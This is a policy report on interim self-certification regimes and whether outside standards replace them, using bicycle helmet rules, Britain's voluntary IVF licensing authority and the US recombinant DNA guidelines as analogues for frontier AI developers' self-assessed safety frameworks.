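# Interim self-certification of new technologies and whether outside standards replace it

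## What self-certification is and how an interim regime can end

Self-certification is a maker's own formal statement that its product or conduct meets a requirement, with no outside check beforehand. Governments accept it for many ordinary goods, and they have also accepted it for new technologies, such as fertility treatment and private spaceflight, when few people outside the field understood them. For new technologies, the arrangement often came with an understanding, written into law or only voiced, that outside standards or inspectors would follow. These arrived within a few years in some cases and never in others.

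Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, now work largely under self-certification. They publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test for and limit catastrophic risks, and they mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. Older regimes that began in a similar way give some idea of what might come next.

### First, second and third parties

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, define conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by who carries them out. The provider of the product carries out a first-party assessment. Someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

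Bicycle helmets sold in the United States, for example, have to pass tests set by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency. In the main test, described in CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, a tester straps the helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it about two metres onto a flat steel anvil. The tester also drops helmets about 1.2 metres onto anvils shaped like a hemisphere and a kerb. The tester needs at least eight helmets of each size, and has to heat, chill or soak most of them beforehand. The model fails if the peak acceleration in any drop is more than 300 times the acceleration due to gravity. Other tests cover the straps, the rider's side vision and whether the helmet rolls off the head.

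If the maker's own staff run these drop tests, that is first-party assessment. A cycle-hire company that tests a batch before buying is a second party, and a laboratory with no stake in making or using the helmet is a third party. The category depends on who controls the work, so ISO/IEC still classes assessment by a consultant whom the maker hires and directs as first-party. Regulators count as second parties because they act on behalf of users. Below, "outside assessment" means a check by any second or third party, whether a government or a private assessor.

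Testing a product and vouching for it are separate acts. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, calls a manufacturer's own attestation a supplier's declaration of conformity and reserves the word "certification" for attestation by an independent body. A supplier's declaration can still rest on someone else's tests. For children's helmets, an outside laboratory provides the independent assessment by doing the testing, but the US product safety regulator, CPSC, holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for issuing the certificate and for its accuracy.

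ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004) deprecates the term "self-certification" as too easy to confuse with certification by an outside body. American regulators use it anyway, and it is the usual term in the debates described below. Under the 2004 standard, a declaration must identify the issuer, the product and the exact requirements, carry a date and a signature, and note any limit on its validity. The issuer remains responsible for the product's conformity, even when citing somebody else's test results. This report uses "statement of compliance" to mean a signed self-certification against a named standard, usually with legal liability if the statement is false.

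### Who writes the standard, and who checks

People debating self-certification often conflate the question of who wrote the requirement with that of who checks whether the firm has met it. Each job can fall to the firm or to someone else, so there are four combinations.

| | The firm checks its own compliance | An outside body checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The firm writes the standard | An AI developer applies its own safety framework | A reviewer examines whether an AI developer kept to its own framework |
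| An outside body writes the standard | Adult bicycle helmets in the United States | Children's bicycle helmets in the United States |

The two helmet entries fall under the same federal regulation. For adult helmets, CPSC's *Rules Requiring a General Certificate of Conformity (GCC)* lets the maker rely on its own testing. For products designed mainly for children 12 or younger, CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third-Party Testing and a Children's Product Certificate* requires testing by a laboratory the agency has accepted. So a government can change who does the testing while keeping the standard nearly the same.

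When the firm fills both roles, little besides its reputation and contracts makes it keep its commitments. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, defines industry self-regulation in roughly those terms and excludes any consortium that sets up independent auditors or accredited laboratories.

An outside check that a firm meets its own standard doesn't show that the standard is adequate. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a developer follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. If a helmet maker promised that its helmet would survive a half-metre drop, an honest laboratory could confirm this, but the helmet might still be useless in traffic.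 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to do both jobs by verifying what developers claim and evaluating their practices against relevant standards. They add that auditing first requires a meaningful set of standards.

The answers to both questions can also be a matter of degree. Industry engineers sit on the committees that write many "outside" standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act gives industry a substantial role in shaping the technical standards and codes of practice that turn the Act's general requirements into concrete duties. Similarly, an assessor whom the firm picks and pays to check compliance is less independent than one whom a regulator assigns. A regime that doesn't fit neatly into one of the table's categories therefore needs a written description.

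### Why governments start with the maker's word

The people who know how a new device fails mostly work for the firms that build it. Liu (2026) observes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that agencies often lack the resources, or are too far from industry, to supply the expertise needed to regulate AI. Supporters of outside checks concede much of this. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose private auditors partly because they do not want to depend entirely on governments having the necessary technical skill, capacity and agility.

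An inspector also needs a standard to inspect against. Carnahan and Phelps reproduce a definition of a standard, with a note that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but people have little experience with a technology in its second year. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are a current example. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, existing standards do not yet reflect what is distinctive about them, so providers keep wide discretion in deciding what the law's general terms mean.

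Legislation also moves slowly. Writers on technology policy call the gap between the speed of innovation and that of law the pacing problem, and many of them answer it with soft law, meaning voluntary frameworks and codes that no court enforces. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, attributes the problem to the speed of innovation, the nature of legislation and the near-permanence of regulation once enacted, and calls soft law the "second-best option". Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, writing that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. Both advocate soft law, but the slowness is real. One American AI bill that Liu follows, which would require risk reviews before deployment, entered Congress in 2024 and again in December 2025, and had not reached a floor vote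 by September 2026. This slowness is also a problem for anyone who promises that a law will follow later, because that law has to get through the same legislature.

None of this explains why makers certify their own bicycle helmets. By the early 1990s three private bodies had published helmet standards, and laboratories knew how to run the tests. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wrote its own rule, one of the three, the Snell Memorial Foundation, urged it to adopt Snell's system of clearance before sale and surveillance afterwards, but the agency refused. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) explains that the agency could inspect factories, seize or recall bad helmets and seek penalties of up to $1.5 million, and that its experience with other products had shown high compliance without outside certifiers. Self-certification was also substantially cheaper.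 The vast majority of makers were already paying for third-party testing voluntarily because they feared product liability suits.

That reasoning matches the general practice that Carnahan and Phelps report. Regulators tend to accept a supplier's declaration where the consequences of a failure are low, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can get bad products off the market. These conditions are reasons to keep self-certification permanently, whether or not the technology is new. A new technology may meet none of them. Its failures may be grave, or it may be impossible to recall, but ignorance, missing standards and slow lawmaking leave the government with few alternatives to the maker's word. I expect the label "interim" to appear mostly in such cases, where officials accept self-certification without thinking it good enough.

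### What makes a regime interim

A regime is interim if its makers, or the law behind it, described it as temporary or as a step towards something stricter. That description can be a date, a stated intention or a promised successor, and some of these are much stronger commitments than others.

The strongest commitment to ending an interim regime is a fixed date. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set day unless lawmakers renew it. A stated intention to replace the regime is not binding. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights as a voluntary code and said it would work with Congress to put the code's principles "into law". According to Liu, a draft bill followed in 2015, but industry said it went too far, consumer groups criticized its loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

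An interim regime with a promised successor falls in between, because somebody has the job of producing the successor. The helmet rule began this way. In June 1994 Congress required helmets made after 16 March 1995 to meet at least one of several interim standards, starting with those of the private bodies, and told the agency to write a final standard based on them. The agency published proposals in August 1994 and December 1995, issued the final rule in March 1998 and brought it into force a year later. The process took nearly five years, even though the product was well understood, the agency had existing standards to copy from, and the law required it to finish.

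Some regimes in later sections carried no such mark, and people merely expected something stricter to follow. This is noted where each one is described.

### Five endings

An interim regime can end, or fail to end, in five ways:

- Replacement: an outside body writes the standard, and an outside body checks compliance with it.
- Partial replacement: an outside body writes the standard, but the firm goes on checking its own compliance.
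- Entrenchment: the interim regime survives past the point at which its successor was meant to take over.
- Lapse: the regime stops operating and nothing takes its place.
- Reversal: a government adopts outside checks and later withdraws them.

The 1998 helmet rule partly replaced self-certification. A federal standard took over from the private ones, but each maker could still design its own "reasonable testing program". Children's helmets must now be tested by an outside laboratory, which completes the replacement for them, while adult helmets remain under the 1998 arrangement. The same regime can therefore end differently for different groups. Another example in Liu's essay is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from 2014. In 2017 the White House required federal agencies to use it, but it remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure.

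Entrenchment is the hardest of the five to identify. Unless the law sets an end date, an entrenched regime looks the same as one whose replacement is slow to arrive, and an observer of the helmet rules in 1997 could reasonably have guessed wrong. The labels also don't measure safety, since a regime can become entrenched because it works tolerably well, and an outside check can be a formality.

### How the cases were chosen

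The eight regimes in the next seven sections were chosen deliberately. In each, makers or practitioners at first vouched for themselves, individually or through their own profession, people at the time expected or argued for something stricter, and the public record is long enough to show what happened next. Among regimes that met these criteria, the eight were chosen to vary in the technology, in who could be hurt and in how the regime ended.

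The eight regimes were selected partly by how they ended, so they cannot be used to estimate how common each ending is. There is no register of interim regimes to sample from, and the selection leans towards those that caused a public argument, because regimes that ended quietly leave less to read. All eight are British, American or European.

A few cases can show that a route exists and the order in which things happened along it. They can also refute sweeping claims, as the helmet rule does for the idea that final standards never replace interim ones. Comparing regimes that started alike and ended differently may suggest causes, but only tentatively, because there are just eight cases and they differ in many ways. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) similarly uses case studies of other technologies to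 draw lessons for AI. A report from RAND, the American research institute, found that none of the historical models it examined is a perfect analogue for governing AI, though each holds lessons for some of the ways people might develop and use it.

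## British fertility clinics and the Interim Licensing Authority

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. In IVF, an embryologist fertilises eggs in a laboratory and a doctor places one or more of the resulting embryos in the womb. No British law dealt with the technique, so its practitioners answered to their profession and their funders. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) recount in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* that the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for research, turned down a 1971 grant application from the technique's pioneers. The MRC did not decide to fund IVF research until 1982.

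The public was also divided. *IVF is 40*, a short history by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which now regulates British clinics, describes both pride in the achievement and unease that science was advancing without apparent control. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its report of July 1984 outlined Britain's permanent regulator before the country had an interim one. It recommended a new statutory authority to license both infertility treatment and research on embryos, with research allowed only in an embryo's first 14 days.

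### The voluntary authority

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the Warnock report in autumn 1984 opposed embryo research outright. Theodosiou and Johnson trace the scientists' response through the archives of the Medical Research Council (MRC). Johnson was one of the Cambridge researchers who campaigned against a ban, so the account is well informed but not neutral. On 6 November, six days after the House of Lords debate, an MRC official wrote that an advisory group had drafted a reply to Warnock proposing "voluntary interim licensing arrangements". The MRC would set these up with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the professional body for the doctors concerned. The official added that Norman Fowler, the cabinet minister for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and might soon ask both bodies to begin self-regulation urgently.

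A week later the heads of the two bodies agreed to recommend the scheme. The Voluntary Licensing Authority began in March 1985. AIM25's catalogue entry for its papers, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, describes the authority as an interim measure until the government introduced legislation. Nobody had set a date for that legislation, and the two sponsors had no power to pass it.

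The Authority issued separate licences for treatment and for research. Centres applied with a specific proposal if they wanted to do research, and members of the Authority normally visited before deciding. Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, puts the Authority's total cost at a modest £82,000 in 1985–86 and an estimated £79,000 the year after, with the RCOG paying a share that the two sponsors had not yet settled. Ministers were not closely involved. When an MP asked about the Authority's first annual report, the health department replied only that it had "noted with interest" the document (Hansard, 1986).

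The Interim Licensing Authority went beyond self-certification by individual clinics because it sent outside visitors to inspect them. However, the clinics' own profession and the Medical Research Council (MRC), a leading funder of their research, had created the Authority. Sir Bernard Braine, who led the MPs opposed to embryo research, objected that the MRC was monitoring the work "without the benefit of a statutory watchdog".

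### The dispute over embryo numbers

The Authority could refuse or withdraw a licence, and its annual reports listed the centres it had approved, but it could do little else. Treating patients without a licence was legal, so the sanction worked only on people who cared what their colleagues thought or who needed the sponsors' goodwill. A university group funded by MRC grants probably needed that goodwill. A private clinic, by contrast, drew its income from patients, and demand was strong. The MP Jo Richardson told the Commons in 1988 that three of her constituents had remortgaged their houses to pay for treatment.

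The best-known test concerned how many embryos a doctor could transfer at once. Most transfers failed, so doctors had a reason to use several. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), the regulator's briefing for peers, gives an average birth rate of 8% per fresh embryo transferred in 1991, against 31% in 2023. But each extra embryo raises the chance of a multiple pregnancy, which is more dangerous for the mother and the babies.

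Ian Craft, a prominent IVF doctor, wanted no limit on the number of eggs or embryos transferred. He had moved to the Humana Hospital in London in 1985, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The death of an IVF legend*. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's obituary, *Craft, Ian Logan*, says that the guidelines eventually allowed no more than four, and that his clinic briefly lost its licence in 1987 because he did not follow them. The obituary attributes this to the HFEA, but the HFEA did not exist until 1991, so the Voluntary Licensing Authority must have withdrawn the licence.

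The Authority was thus willing to use its one real sanction against a famous doctor, but it is less clear whether this harmed the clinic, which could lawfully have carried on without a licence. Observers were not impressed by the Authority's control over practitioners. Richardson, who had welcomed its creation, said in the debate printed in Hansard (1988) that the medical profession had proved "unable to impose objective controls on some of its members". Montgomery, a legal scholar writing just after the law changed, took a similar view in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, describing the Authority's difficulties with practitioners confident enough in what they were doing "to disregard peer pressure".

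### From white paper to statute

The government moved slowly. It published a second consultation document in December 1986, and 70% of those who replied favoured a statutory authority. They included the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which the new body would replace. The government published its plans in a white paper in November 1987. Tony Newton, the health minister, told the Commons in February 1988 that at least half the new authority's members would be lay people and at least a third would be doctors or scientists expert in the field. The authority would grant and revoke licences without reference to ministers.

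Newton defended the pace as "steady, even slow", and promised a Bill only at some point in that Parliament. In October 1989 another minister would say only that legislation would come "at the earliest opportunity", in reply to an MP who still called the body voluntary (Hansard, 1989). By December a minister's written answer used a new name, the Interim Licensing Authority, which marked the body as temporary (Hansard, 1989).

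Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act on 1 November 1990, and the HFEA began in 1991, about six years after the voluntary body did. The Act prohibits anyone from creating, keeping or using human embryos outside the body without a licence, and puts similar controls on the storage and use of eggs and sperm. It bans some activities even with a licence, such as keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is the first visible sign of the body's axis and usually forms at about 14 days. Breaches can bring up to ten years in prison, according to LaTourelle's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

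Within those limits, Parliament left most of the standard-writing to the regulator. Montgomery explains that the HFEA can issue binding directions, and that ignoring one is always grounds for revoking a licence and sometimes a crime. Breaching the HFEA's code of practice is not in itself an offence, but the HFEA can consider a breach when deciding whether to revoke a licence. A centre that loses its case can have a full rehearing inside the HFEA, but can go to court only on a point of law.

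In its first annual report, the HFEA said it had refused licences to two clinics and two research projects because they fell well below the standards in its code. The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992) put the number of applicants at 157. The HFEA's licensing had fully replaced the voluntary scheme, and anyone refused a licence now had to stop the work.

### Why the interim regime ended

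The best-documented explanation is that the scientists feared a ban. In December 1984 the MP Enoch Powell introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have outlawed creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. It passed its second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66 but stalled that June, when its supporters failed to get more parliamentary time.

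The MRC and RCOG had agreed on the voluntary scheme three weeks before Powell introduced the Bill, so the Bill cannot have prompted it, though the earlier hostility in Parliament may have. The Bill showed how little protection a voluntary licence gave. As long as no statute permitted embryo research, any MP could try again to forbid it, and several did over the next few years. A statutory licence would make the research plainly legal, which helps to explain why the Authority supported its own abolition. *The embryo as moral work object* similarly argues that creating the HFEA was crucial to the Act's passage because it made research publicly accountable.

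Asking for a statute was still risky, because Parliament could have banned the embryo research that the interim regime allowed. The government took no position on the research and put two alternative clauses in its Bill, one banning it and one allowing it under licence. Researchers and their allies spent years arguing that the research would help families avoid genetic disease. Five days before the Commons vote in 1990, a team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancy after preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test embryos before choosing which to transfer. Winston believed that the announcement had decisively changed opinion in Parliament.

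Fear of a ban does less to explain why treatment was regulated. Powell and Braine both accepted IVF as a treatment for infertility, so doctors who did no research had less reason to want a statute. It mattered more that ministers already had a working model. Warnock had recommended a single authority for treatment and research, the voluntary body had licensed both from the start, and the white paper kept them together.

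A ready design was not enough. The American privacy code of 2012 had a draft bill, but it found no sponsor. The British plan had an unusual advantage because hardly anyone wanted to keep things as they were. Opponents of embryo research wanted a statute to forbid it, and supporters wanted one to protect it. A few MPs, such as Doug Henderson, doubted the need for extensive legislation, but they lacked wide support. The Authority's trouble with defiant doctors gave reformers another argument, though it was probably not their main motive. Richardson, who made this complaint most bluntly, had supported a statutory body since the Warnock report, before the voluntary one had done anything.

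The small size of the field made outside checks practical. The HFEA counts just over 6,000 IVF patients in 1991, and a single body could visit all 157 centres that applied for licences. With thousands of centres, the same Act might have produced a long queue or cursory inspections. But the field's small size was not itself a reason to impose outside checks, and the United States is a useful comparison on that point.

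### The American Act of 1992

The United States had roughly 500 fertility clinics in 2021, more than Britain but still few enough to inspect. In October 1992, less than two years after the British Act, Congress passed the *Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992*, which combined public reporting of clinics' pregnancy success rates with a scheme for certifying the laboratories that handle embryos.

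The certification half of the law was weak by design. The U.S. Code's *Certification of embryo laboratories* gave the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, two years to develop a model programme for the states to carry out. The CDC released it in July 1999, nearly five years late. Its *HHS Releases Quality Standards for State Certification of Laboratories* (1999) presented standards that each state could choose to use for inspecting and certifying laboratories.

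If any state took up the offer, it had little visible effect on the present system. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (updated November 2026) names only two certifiers of embryo laboratories, the Joint Commission and the College of American Pathologists, both private accreditation bodies. Federal rules on diagnostic laboratories do not cover fertilising eggs or growing and freezing embryos, because none of these is a diagnostic test. The Food and Drug Administration makes unannounced inspections, but under rules meant to stop donated tissue from spreading disease. Professional societies write most of the standards for the rest of the work.

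In some respects, American embryo laboratories in 2026 resemble British ones in 1986. People in the field write much of the standard, and non-governmental bodies check whether laboratories meet it.

The reporting half of the Act has had more effect. In 2021, 453 clinics reported about 414,000 treatment cycles, while another 48 either sent no data or did not approve their data for publication. The CDC lists these clinics as non-reporting, and the Congressional Research Service notes that clinics also have a commercial incentive to show their success rates. But reporting depends on agency staff, and in April 2025 the CDC dismissed the researchers responsible, which paused its monitoring of fertility treatment. Congress has since directed the agency to restore the programme, but by November 2026 the CDC had not published the annual report for 2022.

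The contrast with Britain is only suggestive, since the two countries differ in many other ways, but it counts against the idea that a small, inspectable industry will eventually get outside inspection. Congress asked fifty state governments to volunteer to inspect clinics, whereas Parliament gave that job to one body and made unlicensed work a crime.

### Where the British law is now out of date

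The HFEA told peers in June 2026 that much of the 1990 Act remained fit for purpose. It said treatment in licensed clinics was very safe, with incidents in fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024/25. But Parliament wrote the Act when clinics were mostly in the National Health Service or owned by the clinicians who ran them. Most are now private, often part of larger commercial groups, and patients pay for 73% of treatment themselves. The Act contains no explicit principle of patient protection, and the HFEA says it has very limited or no powers when clinics sell patients optional "add-on" treatments of doubtful value.

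Online services are a second gap. Licences cover physical premises, so a company can arrange almost everything for a patient online and send her to a licensed clinic only for the steps that legally require one, such as egg collection. Some of these companies list an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their prices although the HFEA does not license them. One well-known online provider, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024.

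The HFEA cannot fine anyone. It can suspend or remove a licence, but that may force a clinic to close while patients are partway through treatment, so the penalty is often out of proportion to the fault. The voluntary body of the 1980s had the opposite problem, because a clinic could lose its licence and stay open. The HFEA began work in 2021 on proposals for reform, which would give it more power, and published them in autumn 2023. It has an interest in the outcome, but the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, has also recommended reforming the HFEA. Parliament last amended the Act in 2008, and the way the HFEA regulates has not changed since 1990.

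## Recombinant DNA research and the American guidelines that never became law

Parliament replaced Britain's voluntary licensing of fertility clinics after about six years. American biologists had started a similar system a decade earlier for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium. In 1977 and 1978 Congress worked on bills that would have made the safety rules binding on everyone, but it passed none of them. The rules are still a condition of federal research funding, so they don't bind a company that takes no federal money unless a state or city has adopted them.

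### From the moratorium to Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that an instructor on Mertz's summer course contacted Berg to object, and that Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, put frog DNA into bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and other biologists published a letter asking colleagues to defer experiments that would give bacteria a drug resistance their species did not already have, or that would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

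About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to settle how the work could resume. The meeting is now often cited in debates about new technologies, including AI. Its organisers left military uses and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that the participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over", and that only four or five opposed the organisers' provisional statement on safeguards. The next day a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, adopted that statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

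The NIH, which Fredrickson directed by then, issued full guidelines in June 1976. They had no end date, so they were not formally temporary. The expectation of stricter rules came from Washington. Zimmerman wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for a House subcommittee, that the White House, the NIH and the responsible subcommittees had always agreed that the guidelines should also be enforceable outside NIH-funded research.

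### Containment, committees and money

The scientists at Asilomar had agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. The guidelines therefore set levels of physical containment from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory. Researchers also had to use biological containment, meaning strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

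The required containment level could decide whether an experiment was practical. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and few existed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his cloning work to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. Boyer's new company, Genentech, had chemists build an artificial insulin gene instead. This avoided the restrictions because the NIH had aimed them at unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA.

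Each institution had to set up a local committee, now called an Institutional Biosafety Committee, to oversee the work. An outside body wrote the standard, and each institution checked its own compliance. But the outside body relied heavily on scientists in the field. One of them, Roy Curtiss, warned at a public hearing in 1976 that people might see these scientists as having a vested interest.

The NIH could punish violations by withdrawing money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. According to the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. But the agency had to learn of a violation before it could act. In 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned rat insulin genes using a plasmid that the NIH had not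 yet certified. After discovering the mistake, his laboratory kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory in the same period wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

### What companies were offered

The 1976 guidelines covered only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees, but Genentech, founded that April with private capital, did not have to follow them. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that most companies decided to comply voluntarily.

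The government tried to encourage compliance through patents. Officials explained in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that they had no statutory power to impose the guidelines on a private firm, but could process its patent application faster if the firm certified that it complied "either in whole or in part". This was self-certification in the strict sense, but a weak form of it, since a firm could qualify without meeting the whole standard.

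By 1980 the NIH advisory committee was also reviewing proposals that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly chose to submit, and writing safety guidance for large-scale production. Fredrickson encouraged this work until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies could develop their own oversight. The reviews gave companies expert advice and some public credibility, but federal law did not require them.

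### Why the bills failed

Senator Edward Kennedy's bill was the toughest of the major ones. Under it, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a federal commission would license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. The bill alarmed scientists, including some who had raised the original warning. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that new findings had convinced several of them that the research could be done safely, and that they were lobbying hard against the strictest provisions. Cohen, an inventor on Stanford's patent application for the technique, was heavily involved in opposing legislation. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, objected that licensing and inspection would expose trade secrets to competitors. Kennedy put off action on the bill in September 1977.

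The House then tried a smaller bill, H.R. 11192, introduced in February 1978. It would have applied the NIH's containment rules to all public and private work for two years. The health secretary could inspect laboratories, suspend grants, seek court orders and impose a $5,000 civil penalty, meant for private firms. After a year or 18 months, Congress would review whether national rules were still necessary. Fredrickson called the plan "the most promising solution yet proposed".

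Much of the remaining fight was about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Universities wanted a strong override, and environmental groups opposed it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard withdrew its support for the House legislation when an amendment weakened the override, and that Kennedy's bill had no strong override at all. Both major bills cleared their committees, but neither reached the floor. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the failure partly to animosity between the House committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill.

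The administration spent two months considering whether to bind companies without new legislation, under an existing law on communicable disease. Zimmerman reports that this would have worked legally but many people considered it an undesirable precedent.

Some cities made their own rules. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines and banned P4 work. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, shows that companies there came to prefer local rules to none. When the biotechnology firm Biogen wanted a Cambridge laboratory in 1980, it found that the city had accidentally repealed the ordinance and helped to revive it. The new version included annual inspections. The Genetics Institute gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules and seemed ready to ban the work. Both firms wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so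 they may have tolerated more regulation than firms elsewhere would. Genentech chose its Californian site partly to avoid demands for regulation. Still, the Boston area became the world's densest biotechnology cluster, and 90 communities there had such rules by 2024, so it is hard to argue that binding rules would have crippled the industry.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

The 1976 guidelines lacked a clear procedure for revising them. The NIH added one in December 1978. Anyone's proposed change had to appear in the *Federal Register* at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director then decided. The agency also added 14 members to the committee, including six who were not biologists. Relaxation followed quickly:

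| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | The NIH eases restrictions on work with genes from higher organisms |
| January 1980 | Containment falls for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, and many researchers need notify only their local committee |
| November 1980 | Containment requirements fall again, with further changes to notification |
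| July 1981 | The NIH exempts most work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | The NIH simplifies the guidelines but keeps them mandatory for institutions it funds |

In 1981 the scientists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. Baltimore had helped to organise Asilomar. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the committee's working group on revision, offered an alternative that kept the funding sanction, and the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for it.

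In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of biotechnology products among existing agencies under existing laws. The FDA handled food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants and animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. Agencies with legal powers thus took over much of the review of commercial products that companies had voluntarily sought from the NIH committee. But the framework did not make the NIH guidelines law for private laboratories, where the voluntary arrangement became entrenched.

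### Lobbying or falling risk

People who blame lobbying for this outcome can point to the timing. The bills stalled in 1977 and 1978, but Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions were not substantively relaxed until the end of 1978. The NIH published its plan for a risk-assessment programme in April 1979. So Congress dropped the bills while the official rules still treated much of the work as hazardous. Many of the scientists who assured Congress the work was safe wanted to get on with their research, and a few had commercial interests. Yi argues that efforts to promote deregulation and private ownership contributed to the later relaxation of the rules.

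But the scientists also had evidence, including the discovery that the genes of animals and other higher organisms contain introns, stretches that the cell must cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a stray animal gene in a bacterium was much less likely to produce anything harmful than people had feared in 1975. The hazards debated at Asilomar had still not appeared 15 years later. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, concludes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the research posed no unique dangers, though he thinks the early caution was prudent. The vote of 17 to 3 also suggests that the committee was not simply trying to free scientists from rules.

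Lobbying, the dispute over local rules and quarrels in Congress best explain why the bills failed, while falling estimates of risk better explain why the failure did so little damage and probably why nobody managed to revive the idea. A Senate bill of January 1980 would only have required laboratories not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act even on that.

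Of the eight cases, this one best supports the view that entrenchment can be justified. If researchers find that a technology is less dangerous than people feared, a government has less reason to replace an interim regime with a stricter one. But the evidence has to apply to the activity the rules don't cover. Academic laboratories generally grew bacteria in volumes under 10 litres, while drug production required thousands of litres and raised new questions about waste. And in 1977 no one knew what researchers would find. The House bill would have bound companies during the most uncertain years and then expired unless Congress renewed it, so it offered most of the protection of a permanent law with little risk of permanent overregulation.

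### The guidelines in 2026

The guidelines have been amended many times and remain a condition of NIH funding. Since June 2025 the NIH has also required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. In September 2025 it began a wider review, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from genetically modified material to other biological hazards, including natural organisms that cause human disease. It would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money.

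Under the draft, an institution would submit a written assurance that it complies. The NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last up to four years. The institution's own committee, with at least two members from outside, would still review the research. The NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026) shows that committees could delegate review of some lower-risk work to individual members, but institutions would have to publish all their incident reports. The NIH took comments until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version appears.

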